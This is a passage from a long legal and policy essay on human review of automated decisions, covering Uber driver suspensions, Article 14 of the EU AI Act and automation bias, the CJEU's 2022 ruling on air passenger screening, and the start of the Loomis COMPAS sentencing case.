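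A better objection is that human review takes time, and a driver who is really defrauding passengers can continue while two people read her file. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at Uber's decisions first, which seems too strict for a suspension of an hour or two. A company could let software briefly stop new trips if a person reviews the case the same day and the company pays the driver for the lost time when the flag was false. Having to pay would also give the company a reason to review cases quickly. But the suspension would have to be short enough not to seriously affect the driver, and Uber's assurance that its own suspensions were "usually brief" leaves open how long the others lasted.

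The most awkward objection is that companies will respond to demands for proof with paperwork. Uber already had protocols and a rule that two people must agree. A company that reads the 2023 judgment can add a list of the reviewers' qualifications, a box for reasons and a scripted telephone call without rejecting any more flags. The extra paperwork might even make the review worse, because it would take time away from the driver's case.

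A record of a review is weaker evidence the more easily a careless reviewer could have produced it. Suppose a court starts out thinking that a review is equally likely to have been real or a sham. If every real reviewer ticks a box marked "facts considered", and so do 95 percent of sham reviewers, the tick raises the probability of a real review only from 50 to about 51 percent. A note of a relevant fact that was not in the software's report, such as the closed bridge, is stronger evidence. If 60 percent of real reviews and 5 percent of sham ones produce such a note, it raises the probability from 50 to about 92 percent. Courts should therefore give little weight to standard phrases, and companies gain nothing from making staff write more of them.

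A regulator could also test the reviewers without relying on their paperwork. It could mix 50 flags it knows are false into their ordinary work, using invented drivers so that nobody loses an account. If the reviewers confirmed all 50, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that they catch fewer than 6 percent of such errors. The regulator should choose the flags itself, because a company could pick errors that its staff are sure to spot.

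## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out, before anyone uses a system, what its overseer must be able to do, whereas the judges in the Uber case examined the reviewers' work only after drivers had lost their accounts. The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. The European Commission has estimated that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 percent of the AI systems on the EU market, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis of how the Act deals with over-reliance on AI.

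The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a foreign ministry buys software to assess visa applications, the software company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. That oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It is meant above all for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so it does little to justify selling a system that falls short of them.

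The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. The provider can build in measures such as an on-screen warning, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a daily limit on how many files one person reviews.

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 70 means a 70 percent chance or a place in the top 30 percent. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

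The stop button makes obvious sense for a factory robot. But if a benefits office stops its AI system, claimants still need their money, so a safe state has to include another way of paying them.

An overseer can have all the abilities listed in Article 14 without using any of them. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This duty matters because a provider that supplies an override button cannot stop a manager from forbidding staff to press it.

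Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who copies the first adds nothing. But the two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The exemption is easier to defend when an officer has seconds to decide whether to approach someone than when the decision is whether to detain that person overnight.

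A provider can also avoid all these duties by assessing its own system as posing no significant risk. One ground for this exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can lead people to adopt such a system's output as their decision, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale. The exemption is not available for systems that profile people, which narrows this gap. According to Bauer, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, adding a person also does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in practice overturn its output.

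### Awareness, workload and proof

The AI Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, and as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law names any. They object that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of the bias but not to reduce it. A provider might think a paragraph in the manual is enough. But in Skitka's experiment, students who had a lesson on automation bias overlooked as many problems as those who did not. Other measures, such as a lighter workload, can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

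Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the awareness clause together with the requirement that oversight be effective, so an ineffective warning does not comply. This reading is sensible, but a company facing a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover would reply that if lawmakers had wanted to require less bias, they could have said so in the law.

Demanding less automation bias also has a drawback. A provider can easily reduce the bias by making the system present its outputs as less certain, so that overseers override it more often, including when it is right. Laux and Ruschemeier think the present wording already encourages this. They suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error as long as power does not shift to machines. That choice may be defensible, but it still leaves applicants at risk of being wrongly refused when a sceptical official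 overrides a correct recommendation.

The awareness duty also falls only on the provider, although the deployer could do something about the bias too. Over-reliance depends partly on the design of the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, and partly on tiredness, training, workload and the social environment, over which the deployer has much more influence. Yet Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "necessary" training and support it requires must include measures against the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes.

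The provider could help by writing a maximum daily caseload into the instructions, which deployers have to follow. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because a ministry that wants to save on staff will prefer a competitor whose instructions contain no maximum.

It is even harder to prove that an overseer relied too much on the system. One wrong decision does not prove it, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Repeating the whole process as an experiment for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about automation bias and whether time stamps suggest that they were paying attention.

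Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a provider treats its hiring system as fair if it selects each group at a rate at least 80 percent of that for the most successful group. If four of ten men and three of ten women get an interview, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, and the selection fails the provider's test. The overseer may still consider it fair. The provider's threshold does not bind her, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios.

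Arithmetic would also support her approval. With seven interviews and equal numbers of men and women, the most even split possible is four to three, so the employer would fail the test whichever candidates it invited. An expert who took her approval as a sign of automation bias would be mistaken.

It is easier to show that a system influenced its overseers. Austria's employment service, for instance, could have tested for this by hiding the system's recommendation in some cases. But influence alone does not show that the overseers were wrong to follow the recommendation.

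### A visa officer and the four conditions

The Act does not define effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) proposes a definition with four conditions. An effective overseer has causal power, meaning she can change what the system does or its consequences. She has epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and know what to do about it. She has self-control, so she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. She also has fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risks she is responsible for overseeing.

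Suppose a consulate uses an AI system to estimate whether visa applicants will overstay. An officer must confirm or change each recommendation, and she handles 60 files in a seven-hour day, or one every seven minutes. A nurse applies for a visa to attend her sister's wedding. The system recommends refusal because a large sum arrived in the nurse's bank account last month, which can mean that an applicant has borrowed money to look richer. The money came from the sale of her car, and she uploaded the contract of sale with her application.

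The officer has causal power if clicking "approve" gets the nurse her visa. But suppose every approval against the system's advice goes to a supervisor who takes three weeks, and the wedding is in two weeks. Sterz and colleagues would call approving a "pseudo-option", because the officer only seems able to make a difference. An override that takes the officer some extra effort is unattractive but still a real option.

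Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. Suppose an officer sees a nurse's risk score and understands that a bank deposit is the main reason for it. She does not know that the system ignored the nurse's contract because it could not read the photograph of a handwritten page. The provider could explain the score perfectly without telling her this, even though it is the one fact that would change her mind.

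By late afternoon, the officer has read fifty files, nearly all with sensible recommendations, and her mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a loss of self-control if the work is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. Shorter shifts or more varied work would help more than reminding her to concentrate.

Suppose instead that the officer is fully alert, finds the contract and believes the nurse, but still refuses the visa because the ministry tracks how many of the people she approved overstayed and not how many honest visitors she turned away. Her intentions do not fit her role. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent of the fitting-intentions condition in the Act, which regulates what people do rather than why they do it. The omission is serious because neither a better screen nor more training would have got the nurse her visa. An officer who distrusted everyone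 from the nurse's country could also meet the other three conditions.

All four conditions have to hold for the same file. If each held for 90 percent of the system's wrong refusals, independently of the others, the officer could correct only about 66 percent of them (0.9⁴). The real figure would probably be somewhat higher because the failures overlap, as when a tired officer also reads less.

Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. So if the officer had no way of knowing about the contract, she is not morally responsible for missing it, even though her name is on the refusal. They caution against copying this account into law, where definitions of responsibility vary.

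The definition depends heavily on how much knowledge is "sufficient". The radiologists who gained nothing on average from an AI's good advice had the information and the power to decide, and nobody suggested that they had bad intentions, but they gave the evidence the wrong weight. The definition can count their oversight as ineffective only if sufficient knowledge includes knowing how far to trust the system, which is the hardest thing for an overseer to learn. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different jobs require different amounts of knowledge and power. They don't say how much is enough for a given job, so a court would have to decide.

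### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the same four conditions in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS considers twelve common assumptions about oversight mistaken, including the assumption that overseers can be counted on to make up for a system's shortcomings, but it offers no legal interpretation.

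Two of the assumptions are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over control to a person when something unusual happens. Three more are that the overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

The remaining assumptions are about how people and systems work together. Besides the belief that oversight can compensate for a poor system, they are that:

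- automation does not influence human judgment;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
- overseers have the authority to decide;
- people and machines do better together;
- overseers have suitable means of overriding the system;
- transparency and explanations improve oversight.

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job-seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, much as the Austrian system would have done. Advisers could change a job-seeker's group, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An adviser whose manager prohibits changes would lack the authority that Article 26 of the AI Act requires, even if her job description allows them.

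Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is a case of poor intentions without malice. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets were based on how many notices were issued rather than how accurate they were, and many staff processed them without a proper check.

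Article 14 treats interpretation tools as a help to oversight, but the EDPS presents evidence that explanations can also mislead. In an experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, so a provider should not assume that adding one will improve oversight.

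A collection of failures cannot show how often oversight fails, and some of these assumptions are true in some places. The clinicians in the knee study, for instance, did better with an AI. The list is more useful as a checklist for an organisation before it relies on its overseers. The EDPS also suggests that where overseers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding by itself.

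### Checklists and experiments

An auditor could use a checklist to check whether a ministry complies with the oversight rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives sample items taken almost directly from Article 14. The auditor would confirm that the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to trust the system too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they catch.

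The consulate could easily pass the checklist, because its officers have training certificates, a notice about automation bias and a working override button. To test the officers, researchers might give them 200 files, including 40 in which the system has misread a document. The researchers have to plant errors of this kind because nobody can know whether an applicant who never got a visa would have overstayed. Suppose the officers reject 10 of the 40 wrong recommendations (25 percent) and 16 of the 160 sound ones (10 percent). If the system is wrong in 5 percent of ordinary cases, then at these rates the officers would correct 12 or 13 errors and introduce 95 new ones in every 1,000 recommendations.

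The results differ because the checklist measures whether certain conditions for oversight exist, while the experiment measures what people do under those conditions. Bauer argues that regulators can observe only the procedure, such as who received training, and not the ability to override a system when necessary. An experiment partly addresses this limit by making some of that ability observable.

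An experiment also has limits. With 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 14 and 40 percent. The rate at work may also differ, because officers may look harder when they know researchers are watching, and because one file in five was wrong in the test, compared with one in twenty at work. A good average catch rate does not show that the stop button will work in an emergency, but an inspector can test the button directly.

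Experiments are also expensive. Langer and colleagues note that experiments require expertise in psychology or a similar field, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. That saves money, but the consulate's checklist results would be clear, so nobody would run the experiment that revealed the problem. Auditors should therefore run experiments in at least a random sample of organisations whose checklists show no problems.

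Langer and colleagues also worry that companies can justify almost any oversight arrangement afterwards as the best available. The remedy is to set the pass mark before testing the arrangement. For the consulate, the pass mark would have to cover wrong overrides as well as missed errors, or the officers could pass by overriding the system every time.

### Leaving the details to standards

The best defence of Article 14 is that the law can set the goal and leave technical bodies to work out the details, which they can revise as research advances. The article covers both surgical robots and software that marks exams, and a fixed caseload or training course that suited one would not suit the other. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it follows the relevant harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's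 Official Journal.

Laux and Ruschemeier accept part of this defence. They want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant biases, not just automation bias. Companies would then have to keep up with the evidence as it changes. Similar clauses are common in other regulation, and a standard is easier to change than the Act.

The draft standard on human oversight goes further than Article 14. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards body DIN, has one clause on testing for automation bias and another on awareness of it. Other clauses cover overload, limits on the risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. The draft therefore addresses several of Laux and Ruschemeier's complaints. However, the two clauses on automation bias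 fill less than a page, and a test that providers could design themselves would be much less useful than one with a fixed method and pass mark.

Standards suit questions that engineers can agree on, such as how quickly a robot must stop. Deciding how many honest visitors a consulate may turn away to prevent one overstay is a political and legal judgment, and the people affected by it have little say in a technical committee. Laux and Ruschemeier make a related point about the Act as a whole, which combines product safety law and fundamental rights. Product safety law compares measurable harm with an acceptable level of risk, while fundamental rights require courts to ask whether an interference is proportionate. They also warn that industry may capture the standards.

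Sterz and colleagues explain that following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so judges can still examine whether the oversight was effective. This protects the public if a standard is weak, but a company that followed the standard fully could still lose in court. The defence therefore depends on the quality of the standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### Postponed to December 2027

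The oversight duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date applies to the uses listed in the Act itself, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment belongs to the same package as the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

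Missing standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to produce them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, and the bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The public consultation on the German edition of the draft oversight standard ran from August to 7 October 2026.

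To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, decided that delayed AI drafts could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well, and that they would address any comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route and someone shows that its test for automation bias is too weak, the correction may have to wait for the second edition while companies rely on the first. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and stress that the consultation remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

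On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters more for standards on oversight than for those on file formats, for example, because applicants will have to accept whatever the drafting committees consider an adequate review.

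Until the standards are ready, organisations can use the practical recommendations in *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. They can also test their overseers now, and the results would help the people writing the standards. Until December 2027, someone whom a poorly supervised system turns down for a job or a loan will have to rely mainly on other law, such as the GDPR. Even after that date, Laux and Ruschemeier argue, meeting the AI Act's oversight duties will not by itself take a deployer's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

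## Screening of air passengers and the right to an effective remedy

The AI Act's oversight duties will not bind police and border authorities before December 2027, but an EU directive from 2016 already requires a person to check every air passenger whom software picks out as suspicious. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruling of June 2022 in case C-817/19, addresses whether that directive respects fundamental rights. The judges had to consider whether human review can help to justify screening everyone, which is a larger question than those in the cases about credit scores and drivers.

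### How the screening works

A passenger name record (PNR) is the data an airline holds about a booking, such as the passenger's name, route, contact details, payment and luggage. For every flight between the EU and the rest of the world, airlines must send these records to a Passenger Information Unit, an office that each member state runs for this purpose. The records arrive one or two days before departure.

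Software then compares the passenger records with databases of wanted people and objects, and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to find offenders whom the police do not yet know. In a staff document reviewing the directive, the European Commission (2020) gives examples such as using a travel agency that traffickers favour, taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or packing too much for a short stay.

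If the software finds a match, a member of the unit's staff must review it individually "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or another authority only after this review. The recipient may not act against the passenger because of the automated result alone.

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. (A French association with a similar name brought the complaint against Uber.) Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the CJEU.

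### Five false matches in six

According to the Commission, the software flagged 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019, or 5,900 per million, and reviewers forwarded 0.11 percent, or 1,100 per million. In 2018, the shares were 0.25 and 0.04 percent.

The CJEU concluded from the same document that at least five out of six matches in those years proved wrong on review. The rounded percentages imply that 84 percent were wrong in 2018 and 81 percent in 2019, so "about five in six" would be more accurate. Some of these mistakes are easy to spot, such as when a passenger merely shares a name with someone on a wanted list.

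These reviewers do not approve everything the software gives them, unlike the bank employee who confirms a refusal every four seconds. But the figures don't show whether the reviewers reject the right people. Nobody knows how many of the passengers they rejected were smugglers, and a passenger they passed on may have been innocent.

### A million passengers and 100 targets

Even good software can produce mostly false matches when real targets are rare. Suppose a million people fly, and 100 of them are real targets. The software flags 80 of the targets and wrongly flags about 1,000 other passengers. It has left 99.9 percent of innocent passengers alone, but about 93 percent of the 1,080 or so people it flagged are innocent.

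Most flagged passengers are innocent because real targets are rare. There are nearly 10,000 innocent passengers for each target, so even a tiny error rate produces more false matches than true ones. For at least half of the flagged people to be real targets, the software would have to flag no more than 80 innocent passengers in a million.

A good reviewer who rejects 90 percent of the false matches and keeps 90 percent of the real ones would pass on 100 innocent people and 72 targets. That is a great improvement, but 58 percent of the people she passes on would still be innocent, and 28 of the original 100 targets would get through.

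Because smugglers are rare, it is also hard to judge her work. A reviewer who rejected all 1,080 matches without reading them would be right 93 percent of the time but would never catch anyone. That reviewer's rejection rate would be higher than the one the Court cited. To tell the two reviewers apart, an inspector would have to mix invented but realistic smugglers into the matches, as a regulator could do with false fraud flags at Uber.

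Automation bias may therefore be less of a concern here than in a hospital. Someone who sees more than twelve false matches for each real one learns to expect false matches, and may dismiss a real match out of habit.

### What review adds to privacy and data protection

The case concerned four rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 protects private life, and Article 8 protects personal data and allows its use only for specified purposes and on a lawful basis. Article 21 prohibits discrimination, and Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court.

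A state can limit the rights to privacy and data protection if the limit is proportionate. The measure must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim and go no further than strictly necessary, and the aim must be important enough to justify the harm. The CJEU found the interference with both rights "undeniably serious" because the screening is continuous and covers everyone who flies, even without any reason for suspicion.

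A reviewer cannot undo that interference. It begins when the airline sends the record and, in the Court's view, occurs whether or not the passenger is inconvenienced. Review adds to it for people the software flags, because a stranger closely reads bookings that may reveal their finances, relationships, diet or health. But the reviewer can spare most of them something worse, such as a search or questioning on arrival.

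The reviewer can also limit the system to its purpose. The directive covers only terrorism and serious crime, and the Court added that the crime must have at least an indirect link with air travel. If a match points to a lesser offence, she should drop it. The unit must document her review so that its data protection officer and the national regulator can check whether it was lawful.

The judges held that, because the software makes so many mistakes, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. Poor oversight therefore matters more here than in lending, where a careless loan officer harms one applicant. If the passenger units review carelessly, governments lose part of their justification for collecting the data of everyone else on the plane.

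A government that relies on reviewers to make a measure proportionate should therefore have to show that they do the job well. The Court had weaker evidence than that. It knew that reviewers rejected most matches and that the screening had found some real suspects. The Commission reported that every member state had made the review compulsory through software design and internal procedures. This shows that a review takes place, but a reviewer can follow a procedure faithfully and still choose the wrong people.

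The judges did not rely on human review alone, but also limited what the units may collect and keep. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains that a member state may screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat. After six months, the units may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk. Human reviewers could not have provided this protection, because they never see the records of the more than 99 percent of passengers who match nothing.

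### Discrimination that no single file reveals

The directive forbids criteria based on race, religion, political opinions, health and similar characteristics. According to the Commission, the units' computers block or delete such data, which "excludes the possibility" of designing criteria based on them. This is too optimistic, because a rule that flags late cash bookings for flights to certain cities may mainly catch people who have family there, even though it doesn't mention origin.

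The CJEU held that the ban also covers indirect discrimination. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and reviewers must reject discriminatory results.

A reviewer can do that if the fault is visible in the file, for example when a match rests on little more than a foreign-sounding name. She will find it much harder to notice that a neutral rule flags one group five times as often as others, because each match may look reasonable by itself. Someone has to add up the results by group to see the pattern, and the ban on sensitive data makes that difficult, much as Jobindex found it harder to measure bias after it stopped asking for people's gender.

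So for this right, the checks by the data protection officer and the regulator probably matter more than the review of individual matches. The Court required that the officer have access to the criteria and databases as well as the individual records. It also required the units to set objective criteria for reviewing matches, which should make it harder for reviewers to bring in their own prejudices.

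### Why the Court ruled out self-learning systems

Before the judgment, Thönnes (2021) noted in a piece about the hearing that research and policy papers generally discussed the pre-determined criteria as a likely product of self-learning algorithms.

The CJEU decided otherwise, for two reasons. First, it read the word "pre-determined" as excluding AI in self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". Second, such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why the program had flagged a passenger. Human review would then be redundant, and the passenger might have no effective remedy.

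These reasons do not cover the same systems. Suppose a unit trains a neural network on old cases and then uses it unchanged for a year. The first reason hardly applies, because the network does not alter its own criteria. But if nobody can say why it picked out a particular passenger, the second reason applies fully. Now suppose a simpler program adjusts the weights of ten visible rules every night without human review. The first reason excludes this program, even though anyone could explain its matches. *Spotlight CJEU*, in the lawyers' magazine eucrim, accurately reports a bar on AI "in self-learning systems", which is narrower than a bar on all AI.

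The phrase "without human intervention or review" also leaves room for software to propose changes that a person then reviews. A unit might, for example, have an official approve the software's new weights each week, but this would be real review only if the official could tell what each change would do.

Opacity is the better of the two reasons, because a reviewer and a passenger need an understandable ground for the match. Fixed criteria still have some value, because a judge examining a search from March needs to know which criteria applied then, and a program that rewrites itself may have overwritten them. Saving every version would solve that problem but would not make an opaque version understandable.

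The Court wrote only that understanding a match "might be impossible", so a system whose results people could really understand would weaken the objection. Software that explains its own results would do this only if the explanation reported what actually produced the match. The clinicians who chose worse antidepressants after reading a clear explanation of wrong advice show that a plausible explanation is little protection against error.

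### Reasons for the passenger and the judge

A hypothetical case illustrates what a remedy requires. After his mother's sudden death, a man books a flight out of the EU for the next day and pays in cash. He clears her flat in two days and returns with three heavy suitcases. The software flags him as a possible smuggler.

The reviewer sees a late booking, a cash payment and too much luggage for two nights. She doesn't know about the funeral, and unlike Uber's reviewers she has a good reason not to call him, because a call would warn a real smuggler. The Court required the criteria to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, but his booking contains nothing exonerating. She refers him to customs officers, who open his suitcases, find crockery and photographs, and let him go after he has missed his last train. When the same thing happens on his next two trips, he wants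 to take the authorities to court.

A passenger needs to understand how the screening works to decide whether to sue. The CJEU held that the authorities must make this possible, though they need not tell him the exact criteria at that stage. If he sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where there is a threat to state security. Disclosing the information in stages is a sensible compromise, because smugglers could use the criteria to avoid detection. The right resembles the right to an explanation of a credit score, but it also gives the judge evidence to examine.

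The reviewer's notes help a court examine the software's result. If she wrote that she relied on the late booking, the cash and the luggage, the judge can ask whether those facts amount to reasonable suspicion, which the Court requires before a unit passes anyone on. The man's lawyer can ask how many people with the same pattern turned out to be innocent. But if the software gave her only a risk score of 87 and she wrote "confirmed", she has no reasons to give the court, and the judge would have to trust the score or ignore it.

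This kind of remedy does not depend on whether the match was correct. Even a guilty passenger is entitled to reasons, and more accurate software would not supply them. The claim to reasons differs from the moral claim that a person, not a machine, should judge us, because clear reasons from any source could satisfy the man with the suitcases.

A passenger also has to know that software flagged him. If the officers tell him it was a random check, he cannot use his right to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to seek a remedy. The Court's reasoning therefore seems to require somebody to tell him about the flag, at least when this can no longer harm an investigation.

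### Two readings of the judgment

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* argues that the five false matches in six should have been ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable, and that the Court excused an error-prone system because a person checks its results afterwards.

The false matches alone do not prove this. Terrorists are so rare that even the most careful screening would flag mostly innocent people, and whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them next. It would be reasonable to search a thousand innocent travellers for ten minutes each to find 80 smugglers, but not to hold those travellers in a cell overnight. EDRi has a stronger argument if its complaint is that the judges relied so heavily on a review whose quality nobody had measured.

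On the more favourable reading, the Court showed how review can satisfy fundamental rights. Catherine Forget, a lawyer who represented the Ligue, describes the Court as a "bulwark" that insists on strict conditions (Forget, in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*). The judges let the directive stand but interpreted it so strictly that one legal commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. Under their interpretation, reviewers need objective criteria, enough staff and equipment, and software whose results they can understand. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result where appropriate. Regulators and courts can then check both the review and the software.

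This standard requires much more than a person's approval of each match, and it addresses several of the failures in earlier cases. For example, the Polish job centre advisers whose managers forbade changes would not have met it. Its weakest point is independence, because the same unit sets the criteria and reviews the matches, so staff have to find fault with their colleagues' work. By contrast, when the police later ask for stored passenger data, the Court generally requires prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

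The favourable reading also describes what the law demands, and governments have been slow to comply.

### Slow compliance and wider use

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, reviewed progress almost three years after the judgment. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) reported that some member states had begun to adapt but that there was still a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". Passengers in the other countries may have the rights that the Court described but not the rules they need to use them.

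The EDPB also set out what compliance requires. Passengers need enough information to question both the automated match and the human review that followed it. An independent officer inside the police force is not independent enough to approve requests for stored data. The facts used to target travellers must be capable of supporting reasonable suspicion before the software runs, so a unit cannot flag people on broad criteria and rely on reviewers to remove the false matches. This requirement is hard to meet when targets are rare, as in the example above, where only 7 percent of those flagged were real targets.

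According to the EDPB, two EU regulations from 2025 on advance passenger information (the identity and flight details that airlines collect at check-in) follow the limits the Court set for flights within the EU. Meanwhile, the screening is spreading. Since 1 December 2026, an agreement with the EU has let Iceland obtain booking records from all airlines flying there. Some airlines had previously doubted that they could lawfully hand these records over (Teige, 2026, *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection*). Nandkeolyar (2026) reports in *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* that rules for Switzerland began on the same day.

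Corrêa and colleagues write that migration authorities increasingly use AI to analyse passenger records together with publicly available data, and that police officers review the results. They list the familiar objections to relying on human oversight, but find that regulators still prefer having it.

The 2022 judgment would rule out some of these systems no matter how good the officers were. In the screening before a flight, a unit may compare passenger records only with databases of people and objects that are wanted or under alert, so it could not also use a passenger's social media posts. A system that changed its own criteria would also be unlawful. It is harder to say whether a fixed model that used only permitted data would be lawful, but the answer should depend on whether the officer can explain its matches to a judge.

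Recent migration cases from Hungary, which did not involve AI, suggest how strictly the CJEU might treat an officer who cannot explain why a passenger was flagged. Hungary's security agencies issued opinions that a foreigner was a threat, and the immigration authority had to follow them without knowing the reasons. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes the long dispute that followed. She is not a neutral observer, because she works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which brought many of the cases. In 2022 the CJEU held in an asylum case that the applicant must learn at least the essence of the grounds for the decision. A judge's access to the whole secret file could not make up for the applicant's inability to defend himself.

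Hungary's supreme court responded in 2025 by requiring a public prosecutor to inspect the file and give a view on whether the person was dangerous, but the person would still learn nothing. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case of an EU citizen's relative who had received a return decision and an entry ban. According to its press release (CJEU, 2026), authorities may not be bound by an opinion that gives no reasons and prevents them from examining the person's circumstances, and the relative must be told the essence of the grounds and be able to use it in court.

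An officer who must act on an unexplained risk score is in much the same position as those immigration officials, and a second officer who sees the same score would help no more than the prosecutor did. The duty to give reasons can also change the outcome. Matevžič reports that after the 2022 ruling, Hungarian courts ordered the authorities to disclose their grounds, and in several cases the security agencies issued new opinions that the person was no longer a risk. The agencies may have given up some sound suspicions to protect their sources, but other suspicions may have been too weak to justify in writing, and the officials bound by them had no way of finding out.

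## A risk score in criminal sentencing and the right to a human decision

Hungary's immigration officials had to follow a security opinion that gave no reasons, whereas an American judge who receives a secret risk score may disregard it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that this freedom, combined with written warnings, was enough to keep a sentence fair. The ruling also bears on the philosophical question of whether people have a right to a human decision even if a machine would decide as well or better.

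### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

The judge also received a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with other offenders, and rates three kinds of risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

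The judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

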